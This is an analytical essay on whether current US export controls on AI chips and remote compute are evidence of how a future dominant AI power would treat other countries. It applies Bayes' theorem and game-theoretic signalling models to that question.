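# Does present AI export policy predict how a future dominant AI power would behave?

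## The question and the policy it concerns

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain buyers abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the specialised chips used to build and run artificial intelligence, mainly to keep those chips from companies based in China. Over the same period, some prominent people in American AI have argued that the United States and its allies should first secure a lead in the technology and then offer its benefits to everyone else.

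For outsiders, accepting that argument means trusting a future actor. If the lead grew large enough, its holder would become a dominant AI power, or hegemon, meaning a state, company or coalition that AI has made too strong for others to constrain effectively. Most versions of the argument place this some time after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. People can't observe how such a power would treat others, but they can observe present policy, which withholds chips. The question is how well that policy predicts a future hegemon's behavior.

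### What the chips are for

An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. Developers connect thousands of these chips in a data centre to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output is useful. They then need more chips to run the finished model for customers, which is called inference. The processing power that chips provide is called compute. According to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compute is the most important ingredient of frontier AI.

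More compute has so far produced better models fairly predictably. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a made-up example in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

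American companies design the best of these chips, which gives Washington leverage. Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter controls, cites an analysis that puts the total computing power produced by the Chinese firm Huawei at 4% of the American firm Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If those figures are even roughly right, a rule about who may buy American chips largely determines who can build the strongest models.

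### What US rules restrict in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. A licence requirement stops short of a ban because the seller can apply for a licence, and officials decide under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant can show why they should not. "Case-by-case review" starts without that presumption.

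Two features of the older rules still matter. First, the controls follow ownership as well as geography. When BIS widened the rules in 2023, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence to supply controlled chips to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule therefore covers a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Dublin. BIS (2026) repeated the ownership rule in guidance dated 31 May. Second, the strictness varies by chip. The 2023 rules set a presumption of denial for all the embargoed countries, but in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review, with conditions, for exports of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips to China and Macau.

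None of this covered renting. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still pay a data centre in another country for the use of one, and Anthropic's paper cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models that way in Southeast Asia. BIS moved to close this route with an interim final rule, a kind of regulation that binds at once and takes public comments afterwards. It came into force on 19 November 2026. In its press release BIS (2026) gave the purpose as stopping companies from using remote computing to get round the existing restrictions, and attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The release refers to "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would still write AI.)

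The fullest public account is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients. The rule's central provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. There are more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

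"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the last few years, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Suppose an operator in Norway orders several thousand H100s and has told the seller that it will rent 1,000 of them to a firm with a Shanghai parent. Those 1,000 chips total about 15.8 million units, so the seller needs a licence. The seller would not need one, at least under this provision, if the firm were renting only 500. Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the requirement if the sites operate as a linked whole. An operator who starts with Norwegian customers and later takes on the firm with the Shanghai parent can trigger the requirement at that point.

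The threshold is low by the standards of the field. Amodei's essay repeats a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. He did not think the controls were meant to keep China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and he worried instead about it getting millions.

Data centres that were already supplying this much compute to such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements are contestable.

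The rule's other main provision covers five countries that are under no arms embargo: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Sending advanced chips to or within these countries now requires a licence, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. For those companies, the seller only has to report the transaction. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the official reason, a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there will be diverted elsewhere, and the rule's broader aim of hindering companies from countries of concern in training advanced models on American chips. Sending chips to a Brazilian firm therefore requires a licence even if the firm has no Chinese customers, while sending them to a qualifying American firm in Brazil does not.

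The rule narrows the system in one respect by formally repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have licensed chips worldwide in tiers, but the government had declined to enforce it since May 2025. The repeal also removes a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Models themselves have a shorter and messier history under export law. In the summer of 2026 the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic responded by restricting access for all users, including Americans. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 July that the government had lifted the controls after a crisis of about two weeks but was still running what amounts to a licensing regime for frontier models. Tech Policy Press attributed the difficulty to the design of export law, which regulates things that cross borders.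 A frontier model stays on servers in the United States while customers everywhere use it through the cloud.

### The plan to lead first and share afterwards

The best-known early statement of the plan is "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay that the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected AGI as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) notes in a critical review that he thought "the free world's very survival" depended on who reached superintelligence first. He also wrote that superintelligence "will be the United States' most important national defense project", a line quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He warned that without much better security, American laboratories would leak their key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

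The sharing comes later in his sequence. According to *AGI as National Security*, a set of reading notes on the essay, he wanted a coalition of democracies to build the technology while holding a lead of years rather than months, and then to set up a non-proliferation regime modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. Civilian uses would follow the initial national-security period, as nuclear power followed the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in exchange for promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. In May 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog review of the essay's predictions, found no coordinated democratic coalition and looser export controls than before. The November rule came six months later.

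Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, set out the plan more fully and put the sharing closer to its centre. It proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the "stick") while offering the benefits of AI (the "carrot") to a growing group of countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even the coalition's worst adversaries would find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. The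 optimistic result would be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top.

A country receives the benefits only in return for supporting the coalition or, eventually, for ceasing to compete with it.

Three months later, in the essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote about the export controls directly. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, the world would be bipolar. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while, and they might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He added in a footnote that the goal was to prevent China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the immense benefits of powerful AI in science, medicine and quality of life, because "everyone should be able to benefit from AI."

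His later writing keeps both halves, though the emphasis varies. Anthropic's May 2026 paper calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it describes as a precondition for "favorable terms with authoritarian states", and discusses leverage much more than sharing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that developers slow down for safety without giving up the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) restated the international part of that plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

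### Three outcomes to predict

"Sharing" runs together several things that a dominant power could do separately, and the footnote already pulls two of them apart.

One is sharing the benefits, so that people elsewhere get the medicines, better crops and economic growth that AI produces, whether or not they control any AI themselves. A dominant power could share these generously without exporting any chips.

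Sharing the capability goes further than sharing its benefits, because it gives others the means to produce such benefits for their own purposes. Those means could be chips, model weights, or reliable access to a model. Ordinary cloud access falls between sharing benefits and sharing the capability, because the owner can withdraw it at will, as users of Fable and Mythos discovered. An actor that wants to share benefits might still refuse to share the capability for reasons unrelated to rivalry. For example, in Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Amodei worries that broad access could help attackers more than defenders in biology.

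The last outcome is that the dominant power refrains from coercion. It does not use its superiority to force other people's choices, whether by attack, by threat, or by making them depend on a service and then requiring obedience to keep it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares a country without powerful AI, facing a military that has it, to mice at war with humans. His list of actors to worry about starts with the Chinese Communist Party and also includes democracies and AI companies, his own industry. He also writes that a democratic coalition with the upper hand could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, though the governments being contained would probably call this coercion.

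These outcomes need not occur together. The entente strategy pairs generous benefits with a military threat, so it would do well on the first outcome but might not on the last.

Export policy may bear on each of them differently. Refusing to sell chips is already a refusal to share the capability, so the inference from present to later conduct is most direct there. Predicting that a government which withholds chips would also withhold medicines requires the further assumption that a government which keeps back the tool would keep back what the tool makes, which Amodei denies in his footnote. The two aren't completely separate, since a foreign hospital that wants to run its own diagnostic model needs chips too. Coercion is difficult to predict from export policy because the same licence requirement could serve a government that fears what a rival would do with chips or one that wants a superiority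 it can use.

### Two opposed views

On one view, the restrictions are very weak evidence of how a future dominant power would behave. The United States gives up little by imposing them compared with what it believes is at stake, and almost any government in its position would do the same, even one that intended to share later. The people who wrote the November rule will also probably be out of office by the time some state or company becomes dominant. Whoever is in office then will face a different situation, with no close rival to fear and perhaps far more wealth to give away. Someone can hold this view and still dislike the controls.

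The opposing view is that exclusion, once established, tends to continue. Laws stay in force, agencies build staffs and routines around enforcing them, and officials get used to treating certain countries as places that must not have the technology. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make it harder to change course, so a policy can outlast the reasons for it. A dominant power would grow out of present institutions, and it would have spent the years before its dominance excluding other countries while sharing was only promised for later. People who hold this view think outsiders should give more weight to what the United States does now than to what its AI leaders say will follow.

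## What it means for a policy to carry information

The two views disagree about how much evidence export policy provides. A policy carries information about a question if learning of the policy should change the probability an observer gives to an answer. A policy can matter for other reasons and still carry no information about that question.

First, an observer might learn about an actor's disposition, meaning what it would choose if it were free to choose. Signalling researchers call this the actor's type. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only two types of US policymaker, those disposed to share and those disposed to exclude. A real government might want to share medicines but withhold chips, in which case an observer would need a separate calculation for each.

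### How far an observation should move a probability

Imagine 200 governments, each leading the world in AI. Half are disposed to share and half to exclude. Of the 100 excluders, 90 restrict chip exports. So do 30 of the 100 sharers, perhaps because they fear a military rival. An observer who knows only that a government restricts exports is looking at one of 120 governments, of which 30 are sharers. The probability that it is disposed to share was 50% and is now 25%. (These numbers are illustrative, like all those that follow.)

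Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Let p be the probability of a disposition to share before the observer sees the restrictions. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the restrictions are if the actor is disposed to exclude than if it is disposed to share. Here L is 90% divided by 30%, or 3. The probability of a disposition to share after seeing the restrictions is

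r = p / (p + (1 − p)L)

With p = 0.5 and L = 3, r is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25, as in the count.

Now suppose 90 of the sharers restrict exports too. Then L is 1, r equals p, and the observer has learned nothing. Types pool when they all act alike, as they do here, and separate when they act differently, in which case an observer can learn something from what they do.

The word "likelihood" is easy to misread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the term unfortunate but now unavoidable, and explains that it expresses how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data. Even if an exclusionary government would restrict chips, whether restrictions are evidence that a government is exclusionary depends equally on how likely a sharing government would be to impose them. If a sharer would impose them 80% of the time, L cannot be higher than 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and a 50% starting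 probability that the government is a sharer can't fall below about 44%. The claim that almost any government would restrict chips is therefore important, because if it is true, restrictions are only weak evidence. A leading government's decision not to restrict chips would be much stronger evidence, since if every excluder restricts exports, any government that doesn't is a sharer.

L separates the weight of the evidence from an observer's starting opinion. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick's article in a CIA journal, described a procedure that relied on this separation. A machine stored the running odds, and analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, which the article treats as a measure of how "diagnostic" the item is. Two people who disagree about Washington can likewise agree about L. If L = 3, someone who began at 80% should drop to 57%, and someone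 who began at 20% should drop to about 8%.

### Promises, costly signals and indices

Under the plan to lead first and share afterwards, outsiders must rely on a promise. Game theorists call unsupported promises cheap talk, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes as communication in which listeners cannot verify a claim and speakers can lie without direct cost.

Cheap talk can still inform people. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows a number and a receiver who has to act without knowing it. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only the range the number falls in. They also found, according to Trager's summary in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024), that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

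In the model's standard worked case, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, represents how much of AI's benefits a leading state really intends to share. Outsiders want to match their cooperation to that number, but the state wants 0.1 more cooperation than its intentions justify. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual level of cooperation and the level it wants. Outsiders cannot take an exact figure at face value because the state would inflate it, but they can believe a vaguer statement. In the most informative equilibrium, the state truthfully reports only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the state wanted 0.25 more cooperation than its intentions justified, no statement would tell outsiders anything.

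According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender can reveal everything when interests coincide, but nothing useful when one side's gain is the other's loss. A bare promise to share is close to the second case, because an actor that planned to exclude others would also want their trust in the meantime. Amodei's footnote about everyone benefiting from AI may be sincere, but outsiders can't establish that from the footnote. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. They give official statements a little more credit, treating diplomatic assurances as weak evidence with some value, especially when officials stress the same goals over a long period.

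The usual remedy is a costly signal. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes employers who can't see how productive applicants are but can see their education. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they do better by taking the lower wage. A more productive applicant who studied would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they do better by studying. Employers can therefore tell the two groups apart perfectly, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

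Employers can learn from education only because it costs the two groups different amounts. If each unit of education cost both groups half a unit, anyone who studied would pay 0.75 and net 1.25 at those wages. Everyone would therefore study, and employers would learn nothing.

Spence also pointed out that applicants need not think of themselves as signalling. They study because it pays. Export controls can likewise be evidence about the distant future, even though BIS wrote them to keep chips away from certain companies and not to send a message about that future.

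*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) brought costly signals into the study of foreign policy and distinguished two kinds. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by making a commitment that would be punished if broken, typically by angry voters, so leaders who keep their word never incur this second kind of cost. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged that this does not seem to hold in every real case.

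Robert Jervis, a political scientist, had drawn a related distinction in 1970 between signals and indices. According to Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, actors can send signals "on the cheap", whereas indices are hard to fake because doing so would take too great a sacrifice or because they are too much a part of what the actor is. Spence borrowed the terms but used "signal" for an observable trait that an applicant can change and "index" for one the applicant cannot, such as age. Export controls are therefore signals in Spence's sense, since governments can change them. In Jervis's sense they are partly indices, because a government that gives up chip sales to hold back a rival probably does want to hold it back.

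However, a sincere policy isn't necessarily diagnostic of future behavior. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of social unrest in a rival state. Only observers who believe that governments facing unrest at home start trouble abroad will read it as an index of aggression. Reading export controls as an index of later exclusion likewise requires a theory that connects the two.

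Real observers don't always respond to signals as the models assume. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 documents to examine British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union in two periods. Political leaders sometimes ignored costly signals and relied on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings. This finding describes how people revise their beliefs, whereas Bayes' theorem prescribes how they should.

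### Why "cheap" does not mean "uninformative"

Export controls can reveal what the United States prefers even if they require little sacrifice. Diners in a restaurant where every dish has the same price still reveal their tastes when they order. Yarhi-Milo sets out the standard reasoning for the opposite view, which is that an action requiring no sacrifice provides no credible information because benign and malign actors could equally well take it. This reasoning is sound for words but fails for acts that people care about for their own sake.

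Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, states the condition more carefully. A signal is credible only if sending it would harm a dishonest sender's actual goals, which differ from those it claims, but it need not harm an honest sender. For export controls, the relevant harm is therefore to the goals of a government inclined to share. A government that cared about foreign hospitals getting chips would see the restrictions as harmful even if its own companies lost no sales. If such a government would refuse to impose them, then imposing them is evidence that a government is not inclined to share.

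A government that dislikes excluding others from AI may still restrict chip exports if the security benefit is large enough. Suppose there are two types of government, an excluder and a sharer. Both value keeping chips from a rival at 10, and lost sales cost each of them 1. The excluder also values exclusion for its own sake at 2, while the sharer counts it as a loss of 2. The policy is then worth 10 − 1 + 2 = 11 to the excluder and 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 to the sharer. Both impose it, so an observer can't tell from the policy which type a government is. If the security benefit were 1 instead of 10, the policy would be worth 2 to the excluder and −2 to the sharer, and only the excluder would restrict exports.

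Lost sales cost the same in both cases, so cost can't explain the difference. In the first case, the two types can't be told apart because they share a motive that outweighs their disagreement. The argument that the controls reveal little should therefore rest on the claim that both types would impose them, with low cost as one reason to believe it. The calculation also suggests that a policy's scope may be informative, because two types that agree on a basic control might disagree about extending it to places where the security benefit is smaller.

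An act that requires a large sacrifice can be uninformative too, as Patell and Guest show with a model of reassurance. In the model, a state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and its adversary must choose whether to start a preventive war. The state may be restrained or aggressive, and either type loses 10 if war comes. A restrained state would therefore sacrifice up to 10 for a gesture that prevented war. An aggressive state that expects to gain 50 from exploiting its advantage would sacrifice up to 60, because war would also take away its chance of that gain. Since the aggressive state would accept any sacrifice that the restrained state would, gestures of this kind can't separate the two, however large the sacrifice.

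Outside pressure can also make states with different aims behave alike. Yoder argues that rising states with hostile aims have reason to cooperate while they are weak, because open hostility would provoke opposition before they were ready for it. In the early 2000s, for example, American observers had trouble interpreting China's cooperation with US-led institutions, because a hostile China would have had the same incentive to cooperate. Likewise, a United States that needs allies has reason to supply them with chips, whatever it would do if it no longer needed them.

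Uncooperative conduct is also hard to interpret, because several motives could explain it. Yoder gives the example of the late 19th century, when the United States clashed with Britain over Western Hemisphere disputes that mattered far more to Americans than to the British. Once those disputes had gone America's way, the two countries' goals proved largely compatible on the issues Britain valued most. An observer who had treated the quarrels as proof of general hostility would have been wrong. Restrictions on chips could similarly come from a general wish to exclude or from a narrower fear of one rival's army, and only the first motive would help much in predicting who gets medicines later.

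### Revealing a disposition and causing later conduct

A policy can help predict later conduct in two separate ways. It can reveal what policymakers were already like, or it can change what they or their successors do later. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that international relations scholars had often confused the equivalent concepts, signalling and commitment, before Fearon's work clarified the distinction.

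What we can learn from a policy about the officials who made it is separate from the policy's effects. If officials had tossed a coin to decide whether to issue the November 2026 rule on renting compute, the rule would be no evidence of their disposition, because sharers and excluders would have been equally likely to issue it. It could still cause exclusion later, through path dependence or because the countries it shut out responded in ways that hardened American attitudes. If officials had instead drafted the rule eagerly but lost the only copy before anyone acted on it, the draft would be some evidence of their disposition even though it had no effects.

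Most real policies both reveal something about a government and change its incentives. Mobilising troops costs money, which may reveal a government's resolve, but it also improves the army's chances of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that real cases of sinking costs usually mix mechanisms in this way.

The distinction between what a policy reveals and what it causes affects which objections work. If every official responsible for the controls leaves office, what the controls revealed about those people may no longer be useful, but the agencies and laws they created might still shape policy. The likelihood ratio captures only what the policy reveals, so the policy's effects need a separate estimate.

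### From today's disposition to a dominant power's conduct

Even a perfect understanding of today's policymakers would not be enough to predict how a future hegemon would behave. Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. In the type shift problem, the actor's disposition changes before it becomes dominant, because new people take over or the same people change their minds. In the power shift problem, the actor's behavior under today's constraints is weak evidence of how it would behave without them. Prediction is harder still when the observer doesn't know who will become dominant, since it could be another state or a company.

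Each obstacle can break the connection between today's disposition and later conduct. Multiplying the chances that it survives them gives a simple formula:

change in the probability of sharing = h × k × (1 − g) × (r − p)

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the observed actor is disposed to share, before seeing the restrictions | 0.5 |
| r | The same probability after seeing them, with L = 3 | 0.25 |
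| h | Chance that the observed actor becomes the dominant one | 0.7 |
| k | Chance that its disposition lasts until then | 0.7 |
| g | Chance that the incentives of dominance settle its conduct whatever its disposition | 0.3 |

Strictly, k is the chance that the disposition lasts if the observed actor becomes dominant, and g applies once the actor has become dominant and the disposition has lasted. Laws and agencies can raise k by preserving an existing disposition, which is different from creating exclusion where nobody wanted it.

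With these values, the change is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × (0.25 − 0.5), or about −0.086, so the observer should lower the probability that the future hegemon will share by about 8.6 percentage points. That is roughly a third of the 25-point fall in the probability that today's policymakers are disposed to share.

The formula assumes that if any link breaks, later conduct is independent of today's policy. In this example, all the links hold with probability 0.343. For the remaining cases, the observer has a separate estimate of whether the hegemon would share, and seeing the restrictions doesn't change it. If that estimate is 60%, seeing the restrictions lowers the overall probability of sharing from 56.6% to 48.0%. If it is 20%, the overall probability falls from 30.3% to 21.7%. The drop is 8.6 points either way.

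Raising L alone, to treat the restrictions as much stronger evidence, has a limited effect on the probability of sharing. If only excluders would ever impose restrictions, r falls to zero, but with the other values unchanged, the probability of sharing still falls by only about 17 points. If L is 1, the probability doesn't change, even if today's policymakers are certain to have full control of the future hegemon.

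The independence assumption could fail in several ways. An observer might conclude from American controls that governments in general tend to exclude others, and so lower the estimate for a Chinese hegemon as well as an American one. Voters might react against the controls by electing a more generous government. Or a state that had spent years without chips might become dominant and treat the United States as it had been treated. The formula gives this last possibility no weight because the observed actor would not be the dominant one, even though today's policy would have helped cause it.

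## Whether restrictions are cheap and any government would impose them

The first sceptical argument assumes that the leading country loses little by restricting chip exports, and that a government that intended to share later would have the same security reasons to restrict them as one that intended to exclude. If both assumptions hold, both types of government would restrict exports, so the likelihood ratio L is close to 1.

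The argument can hold even if some governments would not restrict exports, because L equals 1 whenever sharers and excluders restrict equally often. If 60 of 100 sharers and 60 of 100 excluders would impose restrictions, seeing a government impose them does not help us tell which type it is, even though 80 of the 200 governments would have left exports alone. The argument fails only if sharers are noticeably less likely than excluders to restrict exports.

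### What the controls cost, and who pays

Nvidia's accounts give a rough measure of lost sales. In November 2026 the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. It had since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and Kress did not explain why. These sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter. Without them, the company would still have beaten its August forecast of $108 billion, give or take 2%, which assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put the forecast for the following quarter at about $130 billion, which Kress said also included no licensed Hopper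 sales to China.

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's data-centre chip sales in China were "essentially nil" in the quarter to October 2025. Nvidia's total revenue doubled over the next 12 months.

Nvidia might have grown even faster with China as a customer. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call. That was a little over a fifth of Nvidia's revenue at the time, and about a ninth at the pace of a year later. The estimate probably overstates what the controls cost. Huang was lobbying against them, and Beijing was also limiting imports. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. On the same earnings call, cloud companies were described as sold out and supplies of memory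 and manufacturing capacity as tight, so Nvidia could sell chips to other customers if it couldn't sell them to China.

Nvidia's shareholders bear most of this American loss, while the officials who set the controls bear very little. The government does lose some tax revenue. Nvidia must bring eligible chips from Taiwan into the United States and pay a 25% tariff before sending them on to China, so $2.4 billion of sales would bring in perhaps $600 million. Nvidia's loss has still mattered politically, since Washington eased the H200 policy after months of lobbying by Huang.

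Export restrictions also hurt foreign buyers, and a government that wants to share AI would care about those losses even if American companies lost nothing. So even if Nvidia loses little, it doesn't follow that such a government would act like one that doesn't want to share. A government that wants to share would restrict exports only if the security benefit also outweighed its dislike of the policy.

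### A gain that either type would want

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper by Goujon and Reynolds of the research firm Rhodium Group, estimated the effect of strict enforcement. They assumed that Washington would police remote access and chip smuggling and reverse the H200 licences. With strict enforcement, the compute installed in the United States in 2027 would be 12 times all the compute available to Chinese firms, compared with six times without it. If the American total were the same in both cases, strict enforcement would halve the compute available to Chinese firms.

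An excluder would welcome that, but a sharer would also have good reasons to want it. A sharer might fear what the Chinese military could do with the missing half, or want time to be careful. Rhodium Group describes an argument, associated with Anthropic, about AI systems that build their own successors without human help. The argument is that if such systems are dangerous enough to require slower development, the United States can slow down only if China does too. A government that cared about accidents and hoped to share the benefits afterwards could value the wider gap more than an excluder who thought the danger was exaggerated.

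Some people in the United States, including Huang, doubt that restrictions increase security. They argue that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and would give up the leverage that comes from selling to it. Rhodium Group's figures for 2030 put the US lead over China under strict enforcement at 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast. Under a looser policy, in which Chinese firms rent American compute through large US cloud companies, the lead is 5 times with slow growth and 3 times with fast growth. Strict enforcement therefore leaves the United States further ahead for any given pace of Chinese production. But if strict enforcement causes the fast growth, it should be compared with the looser policy under slow growth. The lead is 5 times in both cases, so strict enforcement would bring no long-run gain.

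A government could reasonably decline to restrict chip exports. This weakens the sceptical argument less than it seems to, because the two American camps disagree about how to preserve an advantage over China, and neither wants to sell chips for China's benefit. Someone who wanted to share AI with other countries and someone who wanted to exclude them could each end up in either camp, depending on what they believed about Chinese factories.

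The November 2026 rule on renting compute is especially weak evidence of a government's disposition. Rhodium Group considers closing off smuggling and unregulated remote access necessary under both policies. Even a government that wanted to rent compute to China would want to know who the customers were and to choose the provider.

So L is probably only a little above 1 for the core controls on China. If 95 of 100 excluders and 80 of 100 sharers would impose them, L is about 1.2, and an observer who gave the United States a 50% chance of being disposed to share should lower that to about 46%.

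### Why generous gestures prove little

Patell and Guest doubt that a United States that intended to share could prove it with a generous act. Their base model concerns coercion, the harshest thing a dominant power might do.

1. Chance makes State A, which stands for the United States, either restrained or aggressive. State A knows its own type. State B, its adversary, knows only the probability π that State A is restrained.
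2. State A chooses a signal of size m, which can be zero.
3. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends.
4. If State B does not fight, State A acquires overwhelming power through AI and decides whether to exploit it at State B's expense.

Each side loses c in a war. Exploiting State B is worth V_D to an aggressive State A and nothing to a restrained one. State B loses V_B if it is exploited, which is more than c. In the version with sunk costs, State A loses m whatever happens later.

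| Outcome | State A receives | State B receives |
|---|---|---|
| State B fights | −c − m | −c |
| State A exploits its power | V_D − m if aggressive, −m if restrained | −V_B |
| State A refrains | −m | 0 |

The result follows by working backwards from the last step, where an aggressive State A gets V_D − m if it exploits its power and −m if it doesn't. It has already spent the money m, so it exploits its power however large m was. State B therefore wants to fight an aggressive State A and leave a restrained one alone.

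Suppose that only a restrained State A sent the signal, so that State B fought whenever it saw no signal. An aggressive State A would copy the signal unless m were at least V_D + c, but a restrained State A would fight rather than send the signal if m were more than c. No value of m can meet both conditions. In the earlier example, the two limits were 60 and 10.

If both types of State A send the same signal, State B learns nothing from it and keeps its initial estimate, 1 − π, of the chance that State A is aggressive. It expects to lose (1 − π)V_B by waiting and c by fighting. With V_B = 40 and c = 10, it fights if that estimate is above 25%, however much money State A burns.

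A penalty that State A incurs only if it exploits its power deters even an aggressive State A, provided the penalty is at least V_D. Both types still send the same signal, so State B learns nothing about State A's character, but it no longer needs to. Patell and Guest suggest one way to use chips to create such a penalty. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely, accepting that the host might seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They acknowledge that a country made rich by AI might barely notice the loss, and might be strong enough to take the chips back by force.

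Selling chips to a rival falls between the two kinds of cost. The lost advantage is a sunk cost, but the sale also strengthens the rival and so reduces V_D. An aggressive state would still make the same sales if it had to, because even a V_D of zero is better than losing 10 in a war, but it would then have given away the power that made it dangerous. Large enough sales could therefore make a country less dangerous without revealing its intentions.

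The model exaggerates the problem for milder disagreements. A state that only wants to keep the best AI for itself might not bother with deception, since it gains less from it than a state planning to crush its rivals, and few countries would start a war over access to medicines.

### When exclusion reveals more than openness

If governments that would exclude others pretend to be generous, openness is weak evidence that a government will share. Restrictions seem more informative about a government's intentions, because they make it look hostile, and a government that imposes them anyway must want something badly enough to accept that.

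This seems to contradict the earlier point that if every excluder restricts exports, a government that leaves them open must be a sharer. Which point is right depends on how much governments care about looking benign. We can see this by subtracting a penalty for looking hostile from the values in the earlier example, where restricting was worth 11 to an excluder and 7 to a sharer.

| Cost of looking hostile | Value of restricting to an excluder | Value of restricting to a sharer | Who restricts |
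|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 11 | 7 | Both |
| 9 for both | 2 | −2 | Only the excluder |
| 12 for both | −1 | −5 | Neither |
| 12 for the excluder, 3 for the sharer | −1 | 4 | Only the sharer |

If an aggressive state and a well-meaning one would each lose 9 by restricting chip exports, restricting them shows that a state is aggressive. If neither would lose anything, restricting doesn't help tell them apart. If the aggressive state would lose more, restricting is a sign that a state is well-meaning. This follows from Patell and Guest's reasoning. An aggressive state has the most to lose from alarming its rivals, so it keeps selling them chips, while a well-meaning state has less to hide and restricts exports to protect itself.

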